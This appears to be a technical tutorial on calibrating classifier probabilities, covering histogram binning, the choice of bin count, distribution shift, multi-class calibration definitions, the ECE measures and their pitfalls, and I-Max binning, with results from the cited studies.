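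The guarantee is weaker in that it only limits the squared calibration error to twice that of the best function in the chosen family, plus ε². If no sigmoid fits the true frequencies, more data won't bring that limit to zero. The proof also assumes a smooth family with a fixed number of parameters, whose functions map different scores to different outputs. As Gupta and Ramdas point out, the impossibility theorem means that on some populations every such function is badly calibrated.

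Kumar and colleagues compared the methods with 1,000 calibration images, drawn anew 100 times. On CIFAR-10, where they recalibrated each class separately, scaling-binning had a 35 percent lower calibration error with 100 bins per class. On ImageNet they recalibrated only the confidence in the predicted class, and with 100 bins the error was nearly five times lower. But 100 bins leave just ten images per bin, which is very hard on histogram binning. With one or five bins the methods did about equally well on ImageNet, and for confidence on CIFAR-10 histogram binning was better when there were few bins. (In all these experiments, using the same images for all three steps worked better than dividing them.)

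A simulation in which a sigmoid described the true frequencies exactly tests the theory more cleanly. With 2,000 cases, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared error by 3.7, close to the predicted factor of 4. Scaling-binning's squared error stayed the same within the margin of error.

On the credit data, Gupta and Ramdas found that scaling-binning, which fits a curve before binning, was nearly the best method with 1,000 calibration cases, but plain histogram binning was better with 7,000. A slight error in the fitted curve would explain this, because label noise averages out as the data grow but an error in the curve does not.

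### How many bins to use

A guarantee about calibration alone always favours fewer bins. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, also count the detail that binning destroys. They measure the average squared distance between the recalibrated probability and the true frequency at the original score, and show that it splits exactly into two parts:

total error = calibration error (squared) + added refinement error

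The second part is the refinement error added by giving different scores the same probability. For equal-mass bins, the upper bound on the first part grows like B/N, and the upper bound on the second shrinks like 1/B².

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose that, with the cases sorted by score, the true frequency rises evenly from 0 to 1. The squared calibration error is then about B/(6N), and the added refinement error is 1/(12B²). With 1,000 calibration cases:

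| Bins | Calibration error (squared) | Added refinement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0208 | 0.0212 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 30 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.0000 | 0.0167 |

The best number of bins here is exactly N^(1/3), which is ten, and it would be twenty with 8,000 cases. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that the best number grows in proportion to N^(1/3), and that the total error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and that it doesn't rise too steeply where cases are rare. The first assumption excludes classifiers like the linear support vector machine on the oval data. In their simulation, the errors grew and shrank at nearly the predicted rates, and the total changed little near the best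 number of bins, so a rough choice is good enough.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest fewer bins than the cube root of the number of cases: 5 instead of 10 for 1,000 cases, 10 instead of 17 for 5,000, and 22 instead of 27 for 20,000. They chose these numbers by looking at how quickly their guarantee worsens as bins are added, and they call the choice subjective. Their numbers suit someone who needs an assurance about every bin, but the cube root is better for getting a low Brier score.

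Lost detail matters less if the probabilities are used only to make a yes-or-no decision. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) analyses equal-mass binning for this use. If the decision switches only a few times as the score rises, all the cases in most bins get the same decision, and merging them does no harm. Only the bins in which the decision switches can cause a loss. A rule with a single threshold has one such bin, which holds about 1/B of the cases.

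### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from one population. If the population changes, a larger calibration set makes the estimates more precise only for the original population.

One common change is in how frequent the classes are, while the cases within each class stay the same. Suppose half the calibration cases were positive but only 10 percent of new cases are. By Bayes' rule, a calibrated probability z should become

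w₁z / (w₁z + w₀(1 − z))

where w₁ is the new share of positives divided by the old one, here 0.2, and w₀ is the same ratio for negatives, here 1.8. A bin with a frequency of 0.9 in the calibration set now has a frequency of only 0.5.

Sun and colleagues simulated this change with 1,000 labelled cases from the old population and 100 from the new one:

| Method | Calibration error (squared) | Added refinement error | Total |
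|---|---|---|---|
| Binning on the old cases | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Binning on the new cases | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Correction without binning | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Binning on the old cases, then correction | 0.00019 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

The old bins were off by about 0.13 (the square root of 0.016). Refitting from scratch on 100 new cases removed most of that error but allowed only about five bins, which lost so much detail that the total error rose. The combination worked best because it used the new cases only to estimate the share of positives, and 100 cases are enough to estimate one number fairly well.

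A change in the mix of cases can also make a bin's estimate wrong, even if the probability of the event for each kind of case stays the same, because a bin averages over different kinds of cases. If half the patients in a bin are young with a risk of 0.1 and half are old with a risk of 0.5, the event's frequency in the bin is 0.3. In a hospital where 90 percent of the patients in that bin are old, it is 0.46.

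Gupta and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration case by how much more common such cases are in the new population. This raises the guaranteed limit on the gap by a factor of (U/L)², where U and L are the largest and smallest weights. With weights between 0.5 and 2, the limit is 16 times as large, and restoring the original limit takes 256 times as many cases. The weights must also be known or well estimated, and estimating them requires unlabelled cases from the new population and further assumptions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) deals with confidence under the same kind of change. Its data requirement also grows like B/ε², and each bin needs enough cases from both the old and new populations.

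Independence can fail even when the population stays the same. A medical scan may contain a million pixels, each labelled, for example, as tumour or healthy tissue. Neighbouring pixels usually share a label, so ten scans provide far less information than ten million independent cases. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) extends the guarantees for fixed bins to such data, with a limit that depends on how strongly the pixels within each image are related.

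## What should calibration mean with more than two classes?

With two classes, one score determines the other because they sum to one. With K classes, there are several ways to group the predictions before comparing them with the true classes. If the groups depend only on the highest score, a classifier can seem perfectly calibrated even though every probability it reports is badly wrong. If they depend on all K scores, hardly any two predictions share a group. The notions of multi-class calibration differ mainly in how finely they group the predictions.

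### Four conditions

Write s_k for the score of class k, c for the predicted class, m for its score (the confidence), and Y for the true class. The four conditions are:

- Confidence calibration: P(Y = c | m = p) = p, for every p
- Top-label calibration: P(Y = k | c = k, m = p) = p, for every class k and every p
- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = k | s_k = p) = p, for every class k and every p
- Full calibration: P(Y = k | s_1, …, s_K) = s_k, for every class k and every vector of scores

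Suppose a classifier assigns scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to tumour types 1, 2 and 3. Confidence calibration requires it to be right in 60 percent of all cases where its highest score is 0.6, whichever type it predicts. Top-label calibration requires type 1 to occur in 60 percent of the cases where the classifier predicts type 1 with a score of 0.6. Class-wise calibration applies to every type's score, so type 2 must also occur in 30 percent of the cases where its score is 0.3, whatever the other two scores are. Full calibration requires types 1, 2 and 3 to occur in 60, 30 and 10 percent of the cases with exactly these three scores.

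Full calibration implies the other three, and top-label calibration implies confidence calibration. No other implication holds in general. If every case gets the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the classifier is top-label calibrated but not class-wise calibrated. The reverse can happen too. Here is a four-class classifier that gives only two vectors, each to half the cases:

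| Scores | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.00, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.30, 0.20, 0.50, 0.00) |

Class 1 always has a score of 0.40 and occurs 40 percent of the time overall. Class 2 always has a score of 0.10 and occurs 10 percent of the time. The scores for the other two classes also match their frequencies exactly, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. But it predicts class 1 only in the first half, with confidence 0.40, and is right 50 percent of the time there.

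Even the three weaker conditions together do not add up to full calibration. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give an example with six equally common vectors. The table shows how far each class's true frequency is above or below its score:

| Scores | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
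| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Each score for class 1 or class 2 appears in two rows, and its errors in those rows cancel. The scores for class 3 are always correct. All three weaker conditions therefore hold, even though every vector puts 0.1 of its probability on the wrong class.

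With two classes, the top-label, class-wise and full conditions are equivalent, but confidence calibration is weaker. The earlier two-class example, with scores of 0.15 and 0.85 that are both ten points too low, is confidence-calibrated but fails the other three conditions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mistakenly say that all four are equivalent here.

### One number for two diseases

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, proposed top-label calibration as a replacement for confidence calibration. In their example, a classifier tells half the patients that they probably have disease 1 and the other half that they probably have disease 2, always with a probability of 0.6:

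| Prediction | Share of patients | Share who have that disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Disease 2, 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Over all patients, the classifier is right 60 percent of the time, which matches its stated confidence, so its confidence ECE is 0. The top-label ECE computes the gap separately for each of the two predictions and averages the gaps, which gives 0.4. A patient who is told "disease 1, 0.6" wants to know what fraction of the people told the same thing have disease 1. Confidence calibration only guarantees that, among all people given a 0.6 prediction for any disease, 60 percent have the disease predicted for them.

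On a test set, the top-label ECE is

Σ_k Σ_b (n_kb / n) · |acc(k, b) − conf(k, b)|

where n_kb is the number of cases in confidence bin b with predicted class k, and acc and conf are their accuracy and mean confidence. With the same bins, it is never lower than the confidence ECE, because pooling the classes can only cancel gaps.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of the same cancellation in a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean confidence was 0.545 and the overall accuracy was almost the same. But the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted class 1 and about 0.9 when it predicted class 8. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for predictions of class 4.

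The class 4 gap is less dramatic but more reliable. It comes from roughly 800 images, with a standard error of about 0.01, so it is not noise. Nearly 92 percent of the 10,000 test images were in the top bin, which leaves the other bins with about ten images per predicted class on average. An accuracy estimated from ten images can easily be off by 0.15 or more.

Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE. This ratio is weak evidence that cancellation is common. If each bin is split evenly among ten classes, each group has a tenth of the cases, so noise alone would make even a perfectly calibrated network's top-label ECE about √10 (3.2) times its confidence ECE.

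Pooling also affects comparisons between recalibration methods. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, histogram binning with all classes pooled lowered the ordinary ECE from 0.024 to 0.007. The same recalibration lowered a measure that kept the classes separate only from 0.030 to 0.021. A method that pools the classes will naturally look best on a measure that also pools them, although some of the 0.021 must again be noise.

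### Measures that cover every class

Top-label calibration still ignores all the scores except the highest. To include the others, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* introduced the static calibration error, which bins the scores of each class separately and averages over the classes:

(1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_kb / n) · |o_kb − e_kb|

Here n_kb is the number of cases whose score for class k falls in bin b, o_kb is the fraction of them that belong to class k, and e_kb is their mean score for it. In the same year, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed an identical formula under the name class-wise ECE. In effect, it applies the original two-class ECE of 2015 to each class in turn, with that class as the event. The adaptive calibration error replaces the equal-width bins with R equal-mass bins per class, so every bin has the same weight:

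(1/(K·R)) Σ_k Σ_r |o_kr − e_kr|

Another example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge. A classifier gives two vectors, each to half the cases. The scores (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) go with true frequencies of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) with (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). If every distinct score has its own bin, the measures are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Confidence ECE | 0 |
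| Top-label ECE | 0.10 |
| Class-wise ECE | 0.13 |
| Class-wise ECE with the classes pooled | 0.10 |
| Full calibration error (half the sum of absolute differences) | 0.20 |

The pooled version in the fourth row puts the scores of all classes into one set of bins, so errors of different classes can cancel. Here the score of 0.6 is too low for class 1 and too high for class 2. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that a widely used program for the static calibration error computes this pooled quantity instead of the published formula. They also prove that the pooled error is never larger than the class-wise one, so the program can make a classifier look better calibrated than the formula would.

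Kull and colleagues found that confidence and class-wise calibration differed in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and recalibrated with temperature scaling. They applied the artificial-label test described earlier, with 10,000 sets of labels. Of these sets, 170 gave a higher confidence ECE than the real labels did (p = 0.017), so they could not reject confidence calibration at the 1 percent level. The same test rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The scores for class 2 were wrong in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were wrong in the opposite direction. A single temperature can't correct these errors because it treats all classes alike.

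### Scores near zero

Averaging over classes makes the class-wise error hard to compare between datasets. The ECE of one class is at most its mean score plus its frequency. Over all K classes, the mean scores sum to 1, as do the frequencies, so the class errors sum to at most 2 and their average is at most 2/K for any classifier. This limit is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.002 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

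Gupta and Ramdas's ResNet-50 results show the effect of dividing by K. The class-wise ECE was 0.0046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0022 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the network was better calibrated with 100 classes. The top-label ECE was 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.118 on CIFAR-100, which suggests the opposite, though part of the 0.118 is noise because there are only about 100 test images per class. Without the division by K, the class-wise errors are 0.046 and 0.22, so both measures are higher on CIFAR-100. Reporting the sum instead of the average would avoid this confusion.

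A second problem arises even within one dataset, because with many classes almost all scores are close to zero. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* warns that these tiny scores can outweigh the rest. Equal-mass bins don't help. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, 100 per class, so each of 15 bins holds about 667 images. For a given class, the top bin contains nearly all the images that might belong to it, along with hundreds that clearly don't. An overestimate at a score of 0.9 can then cancel an underestimate at 0.3, while the other 14 bins contain only tiny scores and tiny gaps.

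The remedy proposed there is to leave out all scores below a small threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. Unlike the confidence ECE, this measure still covers second and third guesses, whose scores can be as high as 0.499. However, it gives more weight to classes that the network often favours, because more of their scores are above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it also misses the error when a disease gets a score of 0.005 but occurs in 2 percent of such patients, which may be the most dangerous kind of error. When one class matters more than the rest, it is safer to report that class's ECE separately.

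### Clashing names

Kumar and colleagues use "top-label calibration error" for the error of confidence calibration, which is not separated by predicted class. A low top-label error reported in a paper may therefore refer to calibration with or without that separation, and readers can tell which only from the paper's formula.

The abbreviation MCE has three meanings in these papers. Naeini and colleagues use it for the maximum calibration error, while Kumar and colleagues use it for the marginal calibration error, a class-wise measure with squared gaps and a weight for each class. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) uses it for the mean calibration error, which refers to the full vector. Full calibration is also called canonical, strong, joint or multi-class calibration. Some papers, following Guo and colleagues, call a classifier "perfectly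 calibrated" when it meets only the confidence condition.

### Why bins fail for the full vector

To bin the full vector, an analyst has to divide up the set of all possible score vectors, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Suppose every score is rounded to a tenth. The number of possible vectors is then the number of ways to distribute ten tenths among K classes, (K + 9)! / (10! · (K − 1)!):

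| Classes | Vectors in steps of a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 100 | about 43 trillion |

The CIFAR-10 test set has about one image for every nine of the 92,378 vectors. Real networks give most images one score close to 1, so most images fall into a few cells near the corners, and most cells are empty. The doubtful images, for which the exact probabilities matter most, are spread thinly over the other cells.

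A cell with a single case gives almost no information about calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns the scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The observed frequencies in the cell are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so half the sum of their absolute differences from the scores is 1 minus the true class's score. On average this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, although the true error is zero.

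Larger cells reduce the noise but hide more of the error. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved that with fixed cells and unlimited data, the estimate is at most the true error, as in the two-class case. It equals the true error only if each class's scores are off in the same direction throughout a cell, which is less likely in larger cells. The difficulty also extends beyond binning. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that measuring the distance to the nearest fully calibrated classifier requires a number of test cases that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

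Vaicenavicius and colleagues concluded that with many classes an analyst should examine chosen aspects of the probability vector, for example by merging classes into a few groups or looking only at the k highest scores. A fully calibrated classifier passes every such check, so a classifier that fails one is not fully calibrated, but passing any number of them does not prove full calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into three groups and plotted the result on a triangle, with an arrow in each cell from the mean prediction to the observed frequencies. For LeNet, a small early network, the arrows were short wherever predictions were common.

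They also advised against ranking classifiers by their estimated errors, because the bias can differ between classifiers. In an extreme example, two equally common classes are easy to tell apart, and the test set is a single case in a single cell. A perfect classifier and one that always gives both classes 0.5 are both calibrated, but the estimated error is 0 for the first and always 0.5 for the second. They preferred to test each classifier against artificial labels.

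Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, found problems with this test by simulating 10,000 test sets, each with 250 predictions for ten classes. A version that resamples the predictions as well as the labels rejected a perfectly calibrated classifier too often, and its p-values became less reliable with more classes. Widmann et al. therefore proposed an error that uses no cells and instead compares pairs of predictions, weighted by how similar they are.

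### Which decisions need which notion

Since full calibration is out of reach for most problems, the sensible choice depends on what someone will do with the probabilities.

Confidence calibration is enough when only the total number of mistakes matters. For example, a company might sort parcels automatically and send every label with a confidence below 0.9 to a human. Calibrated confidences let it predict its overall error rate, but not the error rate for parcels to one particular town.

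Anyone who receives a single answer with a probability, like the patients in the disease example, needs top-label calibration. In another example from Gupta and Ramdas, a model gives a 95 percent probability that a cancer is grade III, and doctors recommend an invasive treatment. The doctors need to know how many patients with this prediction don't have grade III cancer. Errors in predictions of other grades don't affect that number.

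A decision about one class, whether or not it is the most likely, calls for class-wise calibration. Kumar and colleagues describe a patient with a 50 percent chance of a benign tumour, a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40 percent chance of something else. Whether she has a biopsy may well depend on the 10 percent, and neither confidence nor top-label calibration ensures that this figure is calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a self-driving car that assigns a 90 percent probability to the road being clear. It should probably behave differently if the other 10 percent is for a person than if it is for an animal.

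Class-wise calibration may not be enough when a decision depends on several classes. Widmann and colleagues compare two predictions for tumour grades 1 to 4, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). The predicted chance of grade 3 or 4, which might call for aggressive therapy, is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Calibrated scores for each grade don't guarantee that such sums are calibrated. In the four-class example from the start of this section, suppose an operation helps patients in classes 1 and 3. The predicted chance that it helps is 0.65 for the first vector and 0.90 for the second, but the true chances are 0.75 and 0.80.

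Full calibration would solve this for every possible decision, and two recent notions are less demanding. Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021. It requires the average loss a user expects from the predictions to equal the average loss that follows, for every decision with at most a given number of possible actions. This still covers a vast range of decisions, and Hegazy and colleagues note that the computation needed to measure it grows exponentially with the number of classes, even with only two actions.

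Their own proposal, utility calibration, starts from a known utility u, the gain or loss for each outcome on a scale from −1 to 1. The predicted utility of a case is the average of u over the classes, weighted by their scores:

v = s_1·u(1) + … + s_K·u(K)

The error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

|E[(u(Y) − v) · 1{v in I}]|

where 1{v in I} is 1 if v lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. For the operation, let u be 1 if it helps and 0 if it doesn't. An interval around 0.65 contains half the cases with a gap of 0.10, which gives an error of 0.05. An interval around 0.90 gives 0.05 too, and one that covers both gives zero because the gaps cancel, so the utility calibration error is 0.05. The calculation involves one number per case, however many classes there are. If u is 1 when the prediction is right, the measure becomes a version of confidence calibration, and if u is 1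 for a single class, it becomes a version of class-wise calibration.

Measuring the error in expected utility is probably the best option when the gains and losses are known, since the decision uses that quantity. A low error means that users can trust their expected utility, but the utility itself may still be low. A developer who publishes a classifier for unknown users can't choose one utility, so they have to check a family of them or fall back on the class-wise error.

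Local calibration is stricter than full calibration. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, require the scores to match the class frequencies among similar inputs, not just among inputs with the same scores. They are concerned that errors on rare kinds of cases, such as cells halfway between benign and malignant, can disappear in an average over more common cases with the same scores. They prove that local calibration limits the error of the full vector, given enough data and some regularity conditions.

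Local calibration does not separate calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. A classifier that always predicts the base rates is fully calibrated, but it is locally calibrated only if every kind of input has those same class frequencies. The result also depends on how similarity is defined, which for images is usually by a neural network's internal representation.

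## How is histogram binning extended to many classes?

Histogram binning corrects one probability at a time, so with K classes a developer has to decide which probabilities to correct and which calibration cases to use for each. The usual method corrects every class separately and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling partly undoes the correction, and with hundreds of classes, binning can also eliminate most of the classifier's accuracy.

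### One recalibrator per class

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed the usual method in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002), a year after their paper on histogram binning. It turns the problem into K two-class problems, each with one class as the event and all the others as the non-event:

1. For each class, fit a binary recalibrator to that class's scores, with label 1 for cases in the class and 0 for the rest.
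2. For a new case, pass each score through its own class's recalibrator.
3. Divide the K results by their sum.

Guo and colleagues used this method to compare histogram binning with temperature scaling, and most later comparisons did the same.

The third step divides each output by the sum of the outputs because the developer fits the recalibrators separately, so their outputs may not sum to 1. For example, outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 sum to 1.2, so the division turns them into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first class occurs in 60 percent of the cases where its output is 0.6, the division has replaced a calibrated value of 0.6 with 0.5.

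Three calibrated values can add up to 1.2 because each is right only on average over its own bin. Suppose half the cases are like this one, and the other half get 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1:

| | Before division | After division | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Second half | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

Before the division, class 1 always has a value of 0.6 and occurs 60 percent of the time overall, and the values for the other two classes match their frequencies exactly. The class-wise ECE is therefore zero, and the division raises it to 0.05. But the division also reduces the average squared distance from the true frequencies, summed over the classes, from 0.04 to about 0.009. The sum of the three values contains information about class 1 that its own bin had lost, and the division recovers some of it.

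Researchers disagree about whether to divide the probabilities by their sum. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, recommend not dividing and treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They add that division gives binning a nearly continuous range of outputs, so its calibration error becomes as hard to measure as that of a scaling method. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, object that people will not trust probabilities that don't sum to 1. They also point out that correcting classes separately is justified only if a class's frequency depends on its own score alone, which is not true of class 1 in the table.

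The undivided values seem better for someone who needs the probability of one particular class. They are unsuitable for calculating expected gains over all the outcomes, because if they sum to 1.2, a bet that pays 1 unit whatever happens would appear to be worth 1.2 units.

### Matching the data to the notion of calibration

Gupta and Ramdas extend histogram binning to many classes with what they call a multiclass-to-binary reduction. The developer first chooses a notion of calibration. Confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration each consist of one or more two-class conditions. For each condition, the method fits a binary recalibrator to the same kind of data that an analyst would use to test that condition.

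Take three calibration cases with scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), whose true classes are 1, 2 and 2. The recalibrators then use these pairs of score and label:

| Version | Recalibrator | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The only one | (0.7, 1), (0.5, 0), (0.6, 1) |
| Top-label | Class 1 | (0.7, 1), (0.5, 0) |
| | Class 2 | (0.6, 1) |
| | Class 3 | None |
| Class-wise | Class 1 | (0.7, 1), (0.5, 0), (0.2, 0) |
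| | Class 2 | (0.2, 0), (0.4, 1), (0.6, 1) |
| | Class 3 | (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0) |

The confidence version pools all the predictions and records whether each was right. The top-label version does this separately for each predicted class, so each recalibrator gets only a share of the cases. In the class-wise version, each recalibrator gets every case, but few of those cases belong to its class. The class-wise version is the 2002 method without the final step of dividing the resulting probabilities by their sum.

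With histogram binning as the binary method, the two-class guarantees carry over. If every bin has at least k calibration cases, the top-label version has an average top-label ECE of at most

√(1/(2k))

and the class-wise version has the same limit on its class-wise ECE. The average is over random calibration sets. With 50 cases per bin the limit is 0.1, and with 150 it is 0.058. Gupta and Ramdas recommend a number in that range. They could not prove a similar result for the divided version.

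They also advise fixing the number of cases per bin instead of the number of bins, because some classes are much rarer than others. They tried this on a forest-cover dataset with seven classes, where the rarest class had 183 of the 40,671 calibration cases. At 100 cases per bin, that class got a single bin, and its top-label ECE was similar to that of the most common class. With 50 bins for every class, the rare classes did much worse, while the common ones did slightly better.

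### Tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Gupta and Ramdas tested these versions on four image networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-110, Wide-ResNet-26-10 and DenseNet-121. They used 5,000 calibration images, 10,000 test images and 15 bins. They also tested two scaling methods with more parameters than temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and Dirichlet scaling recomputes each class's log score from those of all the classes. The table shows averages over the four networks.

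| | Class-wise ECE, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise ECE, CIFAR-100 | Top-label ECE, CIFAR-10 | Top-label ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0049 | 0.0021 | 0.026 | 0.115 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0046 | 0.0021 | 0.024 | 0.112 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0037 | 0.0020 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Dirichlet scaling | 0.0037 | 0.0066 | 0.020 | 0.325 |
| Class-wise binning, divided | 0.0048 | 0.0023 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
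| Class-wise binning, undivided | 0.0030 | 0.0016 | – | – |
| Top-label binning | – | – | 0.020 | 0.139 |

Class-wise binning without division by the sum had the lowest class-wise ECE for seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, and tied for the lowest in the eighth. Dividing by the sum raised the class-wise ECE in every combination, to about the same average as with no recalibration. Gupta and Ramdas conclude that earlier studies had underrated histogram binning because they always applied the division.

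The divided version had the lowest top-label ECE for all eight. Its lead was less robust on CIFAR-10, where it depended on the number of bins and mostly disappeared for networks trained with a different loss.

Top-label binning did poorly on CIFAR-100 because each of its recalibrators had few cases. With 100 classes, 5,000 images give about 50 per predicted class, or three per bin, and the network predicted one class only 31 times. Gupta and Ramdas expect histogram binning to be competitive with at least 200 cases per class and 20 per bin. Part of the 0.139 error is probably noise in the test. The 10,000 test images fall into about 1,500 groups of seven, and with frequencies near 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 0.12. The other methods' ECEs came from equal-width bins, where the noise is smaller because most images fall into a few large groups.

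Top-label binning had a much smaller largest gap for any predicted class and bin. On CIFAR-10 this gap was 0.07 to 0.11, against 0.14 to 0.77 for the other methods. The other methods' equal-width bins are again a disadvantage, since some are nearly empty.

The low class-wise ECE on CIFAR-100 comes with a large loss of detail. With 15 equal-mass bins, each bin holds 333 of the 5,000 calibration images, but only about 50 images belong to any one class. Even if all 50 are in the top bin, the class's frequency there is only 0.15. The recalibrated classifier therefore gives no class a probability much above 0.15, even for images that the network classified correctly with near certainty. In general, B equal-mass bins can't give a class with frequency f a probability above B·f.

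Dividing the values by their sum makes them add up to 1 again, but classes that tie for the top value stay tied. On average, an image is in the top bin of about seven classes. Gupta and Ramdas compared the methods only on calibration errors, which don't reflect these ties.

### Bins that keep information about the label

Patel and colleagues found that equal-mass binning of each class lowered a network's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, from 80.3 to 7.8 percent. No class could get a value above about 0.015, so many classes tied for the highest value.

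Their alternative, I-Max, chooses the bin edges that maximise the mutual information between bin and label, which is how much knowing a case's bin reduces uncertainty about its label. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are positive, and all 10 are among the 20 highest scores. Two equal-mass bins have positive frequencies of 0 and 0.02, and the bin provides 0.010 bits of information about the label. If the edge is just below the top 20 scores, the frequencies are 0 and 0.5, and the information rises to 0.061 bits.

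To find the edges, I-Max alternates between two steps:

1. Set each bin's value to the mean score in the bin.
2. Move each edge to the score at which the values on either side have the same expected log loss, treating the score as the true probability.

For example, the edge between bins with values of 0.1 and 0.5 goes at about 0.27. The steps converge to a local optimum. I-Max then discards the bin values and uses the observed frequency in each bin, as in ordinary histogram binning.

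Patel and colleagues also addressed the shortage of positive cases by pooling the score-label pairs of all the classes and fitting a single set of bins to them. An ImageNet class has about ten positives among 10,000 calibration images, too few to fit even a handful of bins. With pooling, 1,000 images give a million pairs, 1,000 of them positive. But every class then gets the same correction, so pooling can't fix a network that overestimates one class and underestimates another.

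On CIFAR-10, the pooled scores generally represented a class's scores better than a small sample from that class did. For one class, the separate sample was better once there were more than 2,000 images. If some classes are much more common than others, Patel and colleagues pool only classes with similar frequencies.

These are their results on ImageNet with 25,000 test images:

| | Calibration images | Accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Confidence ECE | Log loss |
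|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | – | 80.33 | 95.10 | 0.036 | 0.84 |
| Equal-mass, per class | 25,000 | 7.78 | 27.92 | 0.061 | 3.60 |
| Equal-width, per class | 25,000 | 78.52 | 89.06 | 0.055 | 1.52 |
| I-Max, per class | 25,000 | 80.27 | 95.01 | 0.033 | 0.85 |
| Equal-width, pooled | 1,000 | 80.14 | 88.99 | 0.028 | 1.27 |
| I-Max, pooled | 1,000 | 80.20 | 94.86 | 0.020 | 0.79 |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five highest values. The choice of bin edges preserved accuracy, but most of the gain in calibration came from pooling across classes. I-Max fitted to each class separately hardly lowered the ECE, even with 25 times as many images. With 1,000 images, pooling also lowered the ECE of isotonic regression from 0.126 to 0.021 and raised its accuracy from 77.8 to 80.2 percent.

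The best scaling method in the comparison, based on a Gaussian process, had an ECE of 0.019. Patel and colleagues then kept the I-Max bin edges but took each bin's value from the Gaussian process instead of the label frequencies, which lowered the ECE to 0.012.

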